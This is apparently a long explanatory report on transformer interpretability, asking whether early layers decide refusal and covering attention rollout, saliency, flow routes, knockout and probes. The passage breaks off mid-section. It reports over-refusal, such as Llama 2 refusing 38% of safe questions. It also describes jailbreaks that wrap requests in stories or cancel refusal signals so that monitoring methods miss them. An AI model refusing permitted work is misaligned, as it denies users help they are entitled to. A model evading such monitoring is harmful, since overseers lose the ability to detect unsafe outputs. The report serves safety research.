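# Information flow across transformer layers and whether early layers decide safety judgments

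## How a prompt passes through a transformer, and what it would mean for a layer to decide

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given some text, it computes how probable each entry in its vocabulary is as the next one, adds a chosen entry to the end, and repeats. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use a network design called the transformer, which processes text through a stack of layers, with 18 in a very small model and 32 or 48 in larger ones. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, so somewhere in the stack the model must start to process a request for help with a murder differently from a request for help with a spreadsheet. Much research has tried to find where this happens.

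One answer is that the early layers decide whether a prompt is safe. If so, a monitor could detect that judgment a third of the way through the network, before the model produces a word, and a developer who wants refusals to survive further training would know which layers to protect. Whether this is right depends on what "decide" means, and defining it precisely requires some technical background.

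### From the question to the first word of the answer

The questions "How do I kill a person?" and "How do I kill a process?" differ in a single word. The second is an everyday computing question, since a process is a running program and killing it means stopping it. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) builds a test suite around such look-alikes, editing each safe prompt as little as possible until it becomes unsafe. One of its pairs contrasts "kill a person" with "kill a Python process".

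Before the model receives a question, software wraps it in a chat template, a fixed set of markers that separates the user's words from the assistant's. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) describes a typical template, in which one marker opens the user's turn, the question follows, and further markers close that turn and open the assistant's. The markers after the question are the same whatever the user asked. The software then splits all of this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. We will assume that each word in these two questions is one token. For each token, the model looks up a long list of numbers called its embedding.

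From there on, the model keeps one vector per token position, called the residual stream, and updates it layer by layer. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an output matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities. For the question about a person, an assistant trained to refuse will put most of the probability on an opening such as "I", as in "I can't help with that". For the question about the process, the most likely opening might be "To" or "You".

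The answer boundary is the position whose output predicts the first token of the visible answer. In a model that replies at once, this is the last marker of the template. For models that write out their reasoning before they reply, *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) places the boundary after the reasoning, which can be far from the end of the prompt.

### What one layer adds

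Each layer changes the residual stream twice. Write $x_\ell(t)$ for the vector at token position $t$ as it enters layer $\ell$. In the notation of Weng and colleagues, the layer computes

$$x_\ell^{\text{attn}}(t) = x_\ell(t) + a_\ell(t)$$

$$x_{\ell+1}(t) = x_\ell^{\text{attn}}(t) + m_\ell(t)$$

Here $a_\ell(t)$ is the attention update and $m_\ell(t)$ is the update from the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network inside the layer. Because both updates are added to the state, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes the state at any depth as the original embedding plus every update so far. This sum leaves out a normalisation step, which for a given input mostly rescales the contributions.

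Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so later layers can use what earlier layers worked out without rebuilding it. A layer can remove earlier information only by adding a vector that cancels it. If layer 8 adds a vector that promotes refusal, that vector is still a term in the sum at layer 30, but whether it still has any effect depends on what the 21 layers in between have added.

The attention update is a sum over several attention heads working in parallel. For position $t$, a head computes a query vector from the state there, compares it with a key vector from each position $s$ up to $t$, and converts the matches into weights:

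$$A_{t,s} = \mathrm{softmax}_s\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad s \le t$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The head then averages a third set of vectors, the values, using these weights, and adds the result to the stream at $t$. The MLP update has no such sum over positions. It projects the vector at one position into a larger space, applies a nonlinear function and projects it back, with the same weights at every position. For that reason, as *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) points out, an MLP cannot move information from one token's stream to another's. Within a single pass through the network, attention is the only channel between positions.

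Attention also moves information in only one direction. In language models of this kind, each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it. *Attention Satisfies* (Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023) expresses this restriction as a matrix of attention weights with only one triangle filled. The two questions share every token up to and including "a", so the residual streams at "How", "do", "I", "kill" and "a" are identical in both runs at every layer. Nothing at the position of "kill" can reflect who or what the user wants to kill. The runs diverge at "person" and "process", where attention can fetch "kill" from two positions back and the MLP can work on the combination. The difference reaches the question mark and the closing markers only if attention carries it there.

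This explains why most studies measure at the last position of the prompt. The token there is the same marker for both questions, so any difference between the two states must have arrived through attention. In a model that answers directly, the first word of the answer also comes from this position. But attention in layer $\ell$ copies from other positions as they stand on entering layer $\ell$, so information about harm may form at "person" several layers before any of it reaches the last position. Measuring only at the last position therefore shows the layer where the information arrives, which can be later than the layer where it formed.

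### Where refusal comes from, and how it goes wrong

A base model has only gone through pretraining, in which it learns to predict text. If asked how to kill a person, it continues the text in some plausible way, which might be an answer or ten more questions. Developers use post-training to turn it into an instruct model, which follows instructions and refuses harmful ones. Röttger and colleagues cite OpenAI's observation that an early version of GPT-4 responded helpfully even to unsafe prompts, so later versions needed training to refuse them.

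Comparing a base model with its instruct version therefore helps separate what pretraining supplied from what safety training added. The comparison is imperfect because a base model has no official chat template. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) constructed templates for their base models in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. In their main comparison, Weng and colleagues measured base models at the final input token and instruct models at the answer boundary. Some of any difference between base and instruct models may come from the formatting around the question.

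Refusals tend to open with stock phrases. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports that 72% of 144 bare refusals by GPT-4o had identical wording. Researchers can therefore use the probabilities of a few opening words as a proxy for refusal, and many measurements in this field rely on that shortcut. It works less well on newer models, which phrase their refusals more freely and give reasons. It also misclassifies what Röttger and colleagues call partial refusals, which first decline and then answer anyway. The opposite error also occurs. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) scored about 91,000 responses to harmful prompts both by refusal phrases and with a separate safety classifier. The two scores conflicted in about a tenth of cases, and in most of those the classifier rated the response safe although it contained no stock refusal.

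Refusal fails in two opposite directions. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse, for instance by wrapping the request in a story. Over-refusal is when a model refuses a harmless request, often because it contains an alarming word. Röttger and colleagues tested the Llama 2 chat model with its original system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and found that it fully refused 38% of 250 safe questions. They attributed this to oversensitivity to particular words and phrases, which could easily make a model refuse a question about how to "kill a process".

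Weng and colleagues point out that a jailbreak may succeed because nothing in the network detected the harm, or because the information was there but did not lead to a refusal. The output alone does not show which happened, so finding out requires looking at the layers.

### Early, middle and late

Models have different numbers of layers, so this report compares layers by their relative depth. In a model with $L$ layers numbered from 0, layer $\ell$ has relative depth $\ell/(L-1)$, which runs from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last. Here, "early" means the first third of this range, "middle" the second third and "late" the final third.

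Authors use words like "early" and "middle" much more loosely than a strict division into thirds. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, identified a band of layers that they place "in the middle of the model". For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Lee and colleagues list that band as layers 6 to 12 of 32, so five of its seven layers are in the first third. *Panacea* (2025) treats the effect of disabling the first ten layers of a Llama 2 model as evidence about its middle layers. Conversely, *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses "early" for a layer at 0.36 of the model's depth, just inside the middle third. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) compares the effects of training three different blocks of a 48-layer Qwen model, but the blocks overlap.

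| Model | Layers | Authors' label | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct (32 layers) | 6–12 | middle | 0.19–0.39 |
| gemma-2b-it (18 layers) | 6–11 | middle | 0.35–0.65 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat (32 layers) | first ten | middle | 0–0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 14B (48 layers) | 5–20 | early | 0.11–0.43 |
| Qwen2.5 14B (48 layers) | 17–32 | middle | 0.36–0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 14B (48 layers) | 25–40 | late | 0.53–0.85 |

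The band starts at layer 6 in both of the first two rows, but layer 6 is in the early third of the Llama model and the middle third of the Gemma model. Two papers can therefore report the same layer numbers and still appear to disagree about whether safety depends on early or middle layers.

### Readable, used, settled

A trained network's weights are fixed, so the prompt determines the probabilities of the first answer word before layer 0 runs. In that sense, no layer decides anything. People who say that early layers decide safety judgments must mean something more than this, and they may mean any of three things.

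People who say an early layer decides that a prompt is harmful may mean only that harmfulness is *readable* there. That is, the state after a few layers contains information that separates "kill a person" from "kill a process". The usual evidence is a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on the internal states and test on new prompts. If the harmful prompts are full of words like "bomb" and the harmless ones are about cooking, a classifier that only counts words will also score well, which is why look-alike pairs such as the two "kill" prompts matter. A low score doesn't prove the information is absent, since a network can hold it in a form that a linear classifier misses. Even perfect readability doesn't show that the information affects the answer, because a model could represent harm clearly in every layer and still comply every time.

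The stronger claim that later layers *use* what the early layers have worked out requires evidence from intervention. In activation patching, for example, an experimenter runs the process question, replaces an early state with the corresponding one from the run about a person, and checks whether the model now refuses. But the two states differ in grammar, topic and everything else that distinguishes persons from processes, so a refusal shows that some difference between them mattered, not that harmfulness did. The intervention has to be narrow enough to change the judgment of harm and leave the rest alone. Disabling whole layers is a particularly imprecise test because every later layer works on what the early ones have written. Disabling the first ten is therefore likely to disrupt almost anything the model does, including refusal.

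The strongest claim is that the early layers *settle* the outcome, meaning that nothing later normally changes it. The word "normally" is needed because an experimenter with access to the last layer can force any word. Showing that later layers are necessary for refusing does not refute the claim, since they have to turn any verdict into words. The test is whether later processing of a kind that occurs on real prompts ever reverses the result while the early signal stays the same. Suppose that "kill" triggers a warning signal in the first few layers for both questions, and that the model still explains how to stop a process. Then later layers have overridden the signal, so it did not settle the outcome. Jailbreaks that get an answer to a harmful request while leaving the early signal intact would also be counterexamples. A few robust cases of either kind would defeat the claim in its general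 form, while supporting it would take a wide search, including many hard prompts, that found no such cases.

Even if the strongest claim held for some model, a developer could not conclude that guarding the early layers would protect refusal, because an attacker who retrains the model can change what the later layers do with an unchanged signal. Lee and colleagues compare this to editing facts stored in a model, where the layer that tracing methods identify for a fact has turned out not to be the best place to change it.

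## Tracing information from token to token

When a model processes "How do I kill a person?", the state at the last token of the chat template can reflect the danger only if attention has carried information there from "kill" and "person". Tracing that transfer would show at which layers the harmful content reaches the position where the answer begins. Some methods only record what the network computes on a normal run. Others block part of the computation and measure how the answer changes, which takes more work but gives stronger evidence that the model uses the information.

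### Attention weights

The method that takes the least compute is to look at the attention weights. The model already computes them, so a single forward pass (one run of the prompt through all the layers) produces a matrix of weights for every head. Researchers often average the heads within a layer. If the last marker gives "person" a weight of 0.4 in layer 12, the model may be using information about the victim at that point, but the weight alone doesn't establish this.

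Even when a head gives a position a large attention weight, it moves almost nothing from that position if the value vector there is close to zero. Language models also give much of their attention to a few positions called attention sinks. The most common sink by far is the first token of the text, according to *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025). *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains this by the one-way flow of attention. Every later position can attend to the first token, which can't attend to any of them. During training, the first token therefore becomes a convenient place for surplus attention, whatever word it is.

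*From Senses to Decisions* (Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where attention weights are badly misleading. The model, Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, has 36 layers and takes video and sound as well as text. At layer 31, attention from the last token to the video rises sharply and stays high until the end, as if the model were using the video again before answering. Most of that attention goes to a handful of video tokens that behave like sinks. When the researchers stopped all text tokens from attending to video and sound from layer 31 onwards, accuracy on a multiple-choice test barely changed, going from 42.24% to 42.52%.

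Attention weights are also harder to interpret in the upper layers. The vector at "person" may hold as much about "kill" as about "person" there, so a weight on that position no longer corresponds to one word. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured this effect across the layers of a six-layer model. They trained the model to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural, given openings such as "the key to the cabinets". They then replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word marker and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed. In the first layer, the ranking of words by attention correlated fairly well (0.69) with their ranking by this change. In the other five layers, the correlation never exceeded 0.29, and in two it was slightly negative.

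### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout as a remedy. It uses the same weights but follows them back through every layer to the original words. To account for the residual stream, rollout first averages each layer's attention matrix $A_\ell$ with the identity matrix $I$. It then multiplies the results across the layers:

$$\bar{A}_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}A_\ell + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R = \bar{A}_{L-1}\,\bar{A}_{L-2}\cdots\bar{A}_0$$

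The entry of $R$ in row $t$ and column $s$ is the share of position $t$'s final state that rollout attributes to input token $s$.

Suppose a two-layer model processes just three tokens, "kill", "a" and "person", with invented weights. In the first layer, "person" gives attention of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 to the three tokens. Averaging this with its identity row of 0, 0 and 1 gives 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the last row of this matrix:

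$$\bar{A}_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the second layer, the averaged row for "person" is [0.05, 0.15, 0.8], which lists the share that "person" draws from each position. Multiplying that row by the matrix splits each share according to where that position got its own content in the first layer.

| Position drawn on in the second layer | Its share | Originally from "kill" | Originally from "a" | Originally from "person" |
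|---|---|---|---|---|
| "kill" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| "a" | 0.15 | 0.0375 | 0.1125 | 0 |
| "person" | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.1675 | 0.3525 | 0.48 |

The last token therefore draws [0.1675, 0.3525, 0.48] from the three inputs. Only 0.05 of the share for "kill" comes directly from its own position in the second layer. The rest had already moved to "a" and "person" in the first layer, so you can't see it from the second layer's weights alone.

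On the singular-or-plural task, rollout raised the top layer's correlation with the word-replacement test from 0.29 to 0.71. It helped much less on a film review classifier. There, Abnar and Zuidema compared rollout with a gradient-based ranking and found correlations of at most 0.13, about the same as for raw attention.

Both of those models let words attend in either direction. Abnar and Zuidema warned that in models that hide later tokens, which include all the chat models discussed here, rollout would be biased towards the start of the text. This happens in the example because the first row of the matrix is [1, 0, 0], so any share that reaches "kill" stays there. If every layer had this matrix, the last token's share from "kill" would be 0.1 after one layer, 0.235 after two, about 0.89 after ten and more than 0.999 after 32. The result would be the same if the first word were "paint".

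With more layers, the rows of $R$ can also become nearly identical, so that every position appears to draw on the same inputs in the same proportions. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (*Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, 2026) observed this in transformers that predict a person's age from blood chemistry and similar measurements. They caution that this convergence alone is not evidence that a model has learned anything relevant. When *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to generative models, most of the attention on images collected at the last two patches. On a question-answering dataset, rollout's average precision was 23.1, against 73.7 for *AtMan*'s own method, which changes attention weights and measures the effect.

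Rollout ignores the MLPs, the value vectors that the heads move, and the model's output, and these omissions matter even more for safety judgments. If the questions about a person and a process produced the same attention weights, rollout would return the same shares for both, even though the model refused one and answered the other.

### Gradient saliency

Gradient saliency brings the answer into the calculation. The researcher chooses an answer and computes the loss $\mathcal{L}$, which is high when the model gives that answer a low probability. A backward pass through the network then yields the gradient, which measures how fast the loss would change if each attention weight changed slightly. The saliency score for layer $\ell$ multiplies weight by gradient and adds up the heads:

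$$I_\ell(t,s) = \left|\sum_h A_{h,\ell}(t,s)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{h,\ell}(t,s)}\right|$$

This score is a linear estimate of how much the loss would change if the link from $s$ to $t$ were removed. With a single head, a weight of 0.3 and a gradient of −2 give a score of 0.6. An attention sink with a large weight will score low if it barely affects the answer.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, applied this score to in-context learning, where a prompt contains a few solved examples before the real question. For instance, a prompt might give one film review followed by "Positive", another followed by "Negative", and then a new review to classify. They averaged the scores within each of three groups of links: from the example text to the label words, from the label words to the last position, and between all other pairs. In GPT2-XL, which has 48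 layers, the flow from text to labels was strong in the early layers and then faded. From about halfway up, the flow from labels to the last position dominated. They concluded that the model first gathers information from each example at its label word, then uses the label words to make the final prediction.

They then tested the first half of this account by preventing the label words from attending to the preceding text. Doing this in the first five layers changed the model's predictions substantially. Doing it in the last five layers made almost no difference, and neither did isolating randomly chosen other words. The answer therefore depended on processing in the first tenth of the network, but the last position took up most of the result much later. Refusals could work similarly, with early layers being necessary even though the decision comes later.

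Because the score is a straight-line estimate, it can be far off when the effect of removing a link entirely is not proportional to the effect of weakening it slightly. The score also uses the absolute value of the effect, so a link that pushes the model towards refusing can receive the same score as one that pushes it towards complying.

In *Combining Hierarchical Cognitive Process with Process Supervision for Interpretable Scene Safety Understanding*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same score on a task about safety in the sense of physical danger. They built a dataset of 3,105 short scene descriptions, each with one of five risk levels from "no risk" to "extremely high risk". They fine-tuned several models to go through a description clause by clause, mark each clause as negative, neutral or positive for safety, and then state the overall risk level.

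In the early layers of the fine-tuned Llama 2 model, about 40% of the total flow went from each clause to its own mark, and about 20% went from the marks to the final verdict. The share going to the verdict rose almost steadily towards 100% in deeper layers. Jiang and colleagues interpreted this as the pattern Wang and colleagues had found, with the marks as anchors.

However, a share depends on which parts of the text are compared. When Jiang and colleagues compared the flows into the final verdict from all parts of the text, the words that introduce the verdict, such as "Final risk level:", supplied 60 to 80% of the flow in both the early and the late layers. The marks led only in the middle layers, with a little over 40%. When the researchers blocked the flow from the introductory words, the model sometimes gave an answer that wasn't one of the five levels, so these words seem to determine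 what kind of answer the model gives. A chat template might play a similar role for refusals. A strong flow from the closing markers to the answer would then show that the model had detected the format, which is the same for both "kill" questions.

The study is weak evidence about how chat models recognise harmful requests. Its models learned to write their intermediate judgments into the text, where later tokens could attend to them. A chat model can refuse to explain how to kill a person without first writing a judgment such as "negative". The final judgment in the study was also about how dangerous a described scene was, and a model can rate a fire as extremely dangerous but have no reason to refuse to discuss it.

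### Information flow routes

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, developed a method that includes the MLPs and needs no backward pass. They treat the network as a graph. Each position has one node for its state after the attention update and another for its state after the MLP update, and each edge is a vector that one node contributes to the next. An edge can be the residual stream, an MLP update, or the part of a head's output that comes from one particular token. Every node is thus a sum of incoming vectors, $y = z_1 + \dots + z_m$, and the method scores an edge by how close its vector lies to that sum:

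$$\text{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\left(\lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y\rVert_1,\; 0\right)$$

$$\text{importance}(z_j, y) = \frac{\text{proximity}(z_j, y)}{\sum_k \text{proximity}(z_k, y)}$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. For example, the three contributions (3, 1), (1, 1) and (0, −1) sum to (4, 1). Their proximities to this sum are 4, 2 and 0, so their importances are 0.67, 0.33 and 0.

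To extract a route, the algorithm starts in the top layer, at the position that produces the prediction. It keeps the incoming edges whose importance exceeds a threshold, moves to the nodes at their lower ends, and repeats until it reaches the input. For the refusal of "How do I kill a person?", it would return a pruned graph that leads from the first word of the reply back to the words of the question. Because all the vectors come from one forward pass, Ferrando and Voita could process 50 examples in 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for an automated method based on activation patching.

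Ferrando and Voita also argue that patching depends too much on the comparison prompt. In one task, a model must complete sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Earlier work looked for the heads responsible by comparing such prompts with ones where the first year ended in 01. But a model still has to avoid 00 after 01, so the comparison prompt requires some of the same reasoning. When the first year ended in 00 instead, the heads' contributions differed much more clearly between the two kinds of prompt. Flow routes need no comparison prompt, but they then include heads that are useful for almost any text. To remove these heads, Ferrando and Voita subtracted the routes for a contrasting prompt, which brings back some of the dependence they criticise.

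Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested the method independently as part of a benchmark, *MIB*. They kept the connections that a method ranked highest, replaced the rest with their values from a different prompt, and measured how much the model's preference for the right answer differed from the full model's. They repeated this with ten different sizes of the kept set and combined the results into a score, where 0 is perfect. The table compares the method's scores on Llama-3.1 8B with those of a random selection and a version of attribution patching, which uses gradients to approximate activation patching.

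| Task | Random selection | Information flow routes | Attribution patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out which person receives an object | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Simple multiple-choice questions | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| School science, easy | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| School science, hard | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.22 |

Flow routes did better than chance on three of the five tasks and slightly worse than chance on the other two. They may trail attribution patching partly because the test scores methods on finding what distinguishes two prompts, while flow routes collect everything that contributed to the output for one prompt. This weakness is relevant to refusals, because the question there is also what distinguishes two prompts.

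The method can also miss contributions that cancel part of the sum. In the example above, the vector (0, −1) scores zero even though it reduced the second entry of the sum from 2 to 1. If that entry represented a tendency to refuse, the method would discard the contribution that weakened it. A jailbreak that works by cancelling a refusal signal might therefore not appear in the extracted route.

### Attention knockout

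With attention knockout, researchers block chosen links and observe what happens to the answer. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, introduced it by adding a term $M$ to the attention formula:

$$A_{t,s} = \mathrm{softmax}_s\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} + M_{t,s}\right)$$

Setting $M_{t,s}$ to minus infinity makes the weight from position $t$ to position $s$ exactly zero, and the softmax spreads the freed weight over the positions that remain. The researcher does this for all heads in several neighbouring layers and computes the relative change in the probability of the original answer:

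$$\Delta p = \frac{p_{\text{knockout}} - p_{\text{base}}}{p_{\text{base}}}$$

A $\Delta p$ of −0.6 means that the answer's probability falls by 60%, for example from 0.95 to 0.38. Sliding the block of layers, called the window, up the network shows in which layers the link matters.

Geva and colleagues used the method to study how models recall facts. Given "Beats Music is owned by", a model should continue with "Apple". They took about 1,200 such prompts that GPT-2 and GPT-J each completed correctly. They then blocked the last position from attending either to the subject ("Beats Music") or to the other words. Blocking the subject in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words in earlier layers cut it by 35 to 45%. The last position thus first picks up the relation in the prompt (here, ownership), then extracts the matching fact from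 the subject. By then, the early layers have added related information to the subject's position, mainly through their MLPs.

Later studies confirmed parts of this picture. In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) repeated the knockouts on GPT-2, Llama 3 and Mistral, as well as on Mamba models, which do not use standard attention. In every model, the answer depended on information moving from the subject to the last position in what they call the late-intermediate layers. The timing for the other words was less consistent. GPT-2 depended on them in the very early layers, while the Mamba models depended on them only later. In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a different method, decoding the state at the last position layer by layer, and found the original order in Llama-3.2-3B. The relation, for example "religion",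 was most often the top word around layer 16, and switches to the correct answer were most common at layer 21.

The claim about early MLPs did not generalise as well. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) examined 17 models. They removed whole attention or MLP updates at the subject's last token, a coarser intervention than blocking single links. Early MLPs mattered most in the GPT and Llama models, but early attention contributed more in Qwen models and the DeepSeek models built on Qwen. If model families differ this much in how they recall facts, such as Apple's ownership of Beats Music, a result about refusal in one family may not hold for another.

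Knockout can also show at which layers information moves. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines trigger words that make a 32-layer model change language. Blocking access to the trigger's position in every layer removed the trigger's effect, but blocking it only in the late layers changed nothing, because the model had already copied the information elsewhere. Suharitdamrong and colleagues found a similar pattern in their video model. Information from the video and sound moved into the words of the question at middle layers and from there to the last position at late layers, with no direct route. On another benchmark, deleting the video and sound tokens at layer 26 and the question's words (apart from the answer options) at layer 29 raised overall accuracy slightly, from 45.75% to 46.23%.

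All such results depend on the width of the window. If it is too narrow, the information passes through neighbouring layers instead, and if it is too wide, the researcher cannot tell which layers mattered. Suharitdamrong and colleagues tried windows from 1 to 11 layers and settled on 7, because windows of 1 and 3 gave weak, noisy effects and 11 blurred the location. *Instruction Anchor* (2026) reports that the main patterns stayed the same across several widths around its default of 3. Endy and colleagues also found stable overall patterns, but their usual window of 9 covered 37.5% of the layers in their smallest models and distorted the results there. In a 32-layer model, a 9-layer window is almost as wide as the whole early third. An effect centred on layer 10 could come from anywhere between layer 6 and layer 14, so such a study could not settle whether a judgment forms early or in the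 middle.

A drop in probability also does not prove that the blocked link carried relevant information. Endy and colleagues found that blocking the first token hurt nearly all the transformers they tested, although its meaning usually has little to do with the fact being recalled. Attention heads probably use the first token as a sink for surplus attention, so blocking it forces that attention onto other words. In one type of Mamba model, stopping the last token from using its own content in the final layers raised the probability of the right answer to nearly 1, which they could not explain. Knockout puts a network into states that never occur in normal use, and this may cause some of the measured effects.

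### What the methods could show about a refusal

| Method | Needs beyond one forward pass | Measures | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | nothing | how heads distribute their attention | observes |
| Attention rollout | matrix multiplication | each input's share under a fixed mixing rule | observes |
| Gradient saliency | a chosen answer and a backward pass | estimated effect of each link on that answer | observes |
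| Information flow routes | distances between vectors | how close each contribution lies to the state it helps to form | observes |
| Attention knockout | a chosen answer and another run for each set of blocked links | actual change in the answer's probability | intervenes |

Gradient saliency comes closest to an intervention because it estimates the effect of blocking a link, but it does so without changing how the network runs. Any of the observing methods might show more information flowing to the last marker from "person" than from "process". That result would fit equally well with a model that recognises the danger or one that simply gives more attention to people than to software.

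Knockout could establish that the refusal depends on the link. The experimenter would block all later positions from attending to "person", window by window, because blocking only the last marker would still let the question mark pass the information on. They would measure the total probability of all the common refusal openings, since the model might switch from "I" to "Sorry" and still refuse. The experiment also needs a control. Without access to "person", the model has little more than "How do I kill a", and it may stop refusing only because it can no longer give any sensible reply. A fair comparison would block the same number of links from other words, as Wang and colleagues did. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) applies the same logic to whole heads. It selects likely refusal heads by their attention weights and compares the effect of removing them with the effect of removing random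 heads.

The choice of prompts also limits the conclusions. Geva et al. and Suharitdamrong et al. ran their knockouts only on prompts that the model had answered correctly. A safety study that did the same would test only harmful requests that the model refuses. It would leave out successful jailbreaks, which are among the cases that could show later layers overriding an early signal.

If blocking the question from layer 18 onwards has no effect on the refusal, the positions after the question have already received all the necessary information from it by that layer. The outcome may still be undecided, because later layers can transform that information. Knockout also cannot reveal what information passed along the link, as Endy and colleagues acknowledge. It could be a judgment that the request is harmful, or only the fact that the object of "kill" is a person, which later layers have yet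 to evaluate. Distinguishing these possibilities requires examining the states themselves or replacing them through activation patching.

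## Reading and replacing the state of a layer

Researchers have to examine the residual stream to find out what information attention has carried to the end of the prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, the stream holds 4,096 numbers per token at every layer, and none of them is labeled "harmful" or anything else. Researchers can interpret these numbers by comparing them across prompts or converting them into words. They can also test whether the model uses the numbers by replacing them with numbers from another run and measuring how the answer changes.

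### Linear probes

To train a linear probe, researchers run harmful and harmless prompts through the model, record the vector $h$ at one layer and position, and fit a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, so that $\hat{y}$ estimates the probability that the prompt is harmful. Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$ and leaves the language model unchanged. The researchers then score new prompts and compute the AUC. If three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the harmful prompt scores higher in five of the six harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUC is 0.83.

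Weng and colleagues also train probes on the attention and MLP updates. A probe on an update can have a high AUC even if the update adds nothing new, because the stream may already have held the same information. They therefore measure how much each update changes the AUC of probes on the stream.

A probe can also score highly just because it is flexible. With thousands of numbers per state and only a few hundred prompts, a linear formula can fit almost any labelling of its training prompts. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, reports that probes for politically sensitive content can reach 100% accuracy whether their training labels are real or shuffled. When tested on a political category left out of training, the probes trained on real labels kept an accuracy of 91 to 100%, while those trained on shuffled labels fell to chance.

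*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) turned this check into a measure. A control task gives each word a random but fixed label, which a probe can learn only by memorising. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) shows why the subtraction matters. When small neural-network probes read the colour of a named object from a model's state, their ten best guesses included the right colour 82 to 88% of the time. Control probes trained on shuffled colours scored 88 to 99%, because objects come in so few common colours that a probe can do well without using the state.

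A control that shuffles all the labels can miss subtler shortcuts. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict success from states at different points in a model's written reasoning. Success rates vary with position, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. The control therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position. The real probes still scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.28 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. A study of harmfulness could control for prompt length in the same way, by shuffling labels only among prompts of equal length.

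Low selectivity is harder to interpret, because accuracy on the control task depends on the states as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that this accuracy dropped substantially when the states came from a random model instead of a trained one. A state that holds a lot of detail about each word makes it easier for the probe to memorise the control labels.

Controls of this kind don't help if the labels mix two properties. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, wanted a probe that would pick up the refusal mechanism rather than topics such as weapons. They labelled each query by whether the model refused it, then kept only the harmful queries it refused and the safe ones it answered. But every refused query in the remaining data is also harmful, so a probe can still succeed by topic alone. Separating refusal from topic would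 require harmful queries that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

### Difference of means and cosine similarity

A simpler way to find a direction is to subtract the average state of one group from that of the other:

$$d = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}$$

Suppose states had only two numbers, with harmful prompts at (4, 1) and (6, 1) and harmless ones at (1, 2) and (1, 0). The averages are (5, 1) and (1, 1), so $d$ is (4, 0). Multiplying a new state by $d$, entry by entry, and adding up the results gives a score for how far the state lies in the harmful direction. An experimenter can also add $d$ to a harmless state, which is called steering, and see whether the model refuses.

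The method needs no training, but $d$ picks up every average difference between the groups. If the harmful prompts are mostly questions and the harmless ones mostly commands, $d$ will partly encode grammar. In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) reduce this problem with pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as requests to make a "bomb" or a "model" from everyday items. But they average the states over the generated answers, so their direction also reflects how refusals are worded.

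Cosine similarity compares two states directly:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

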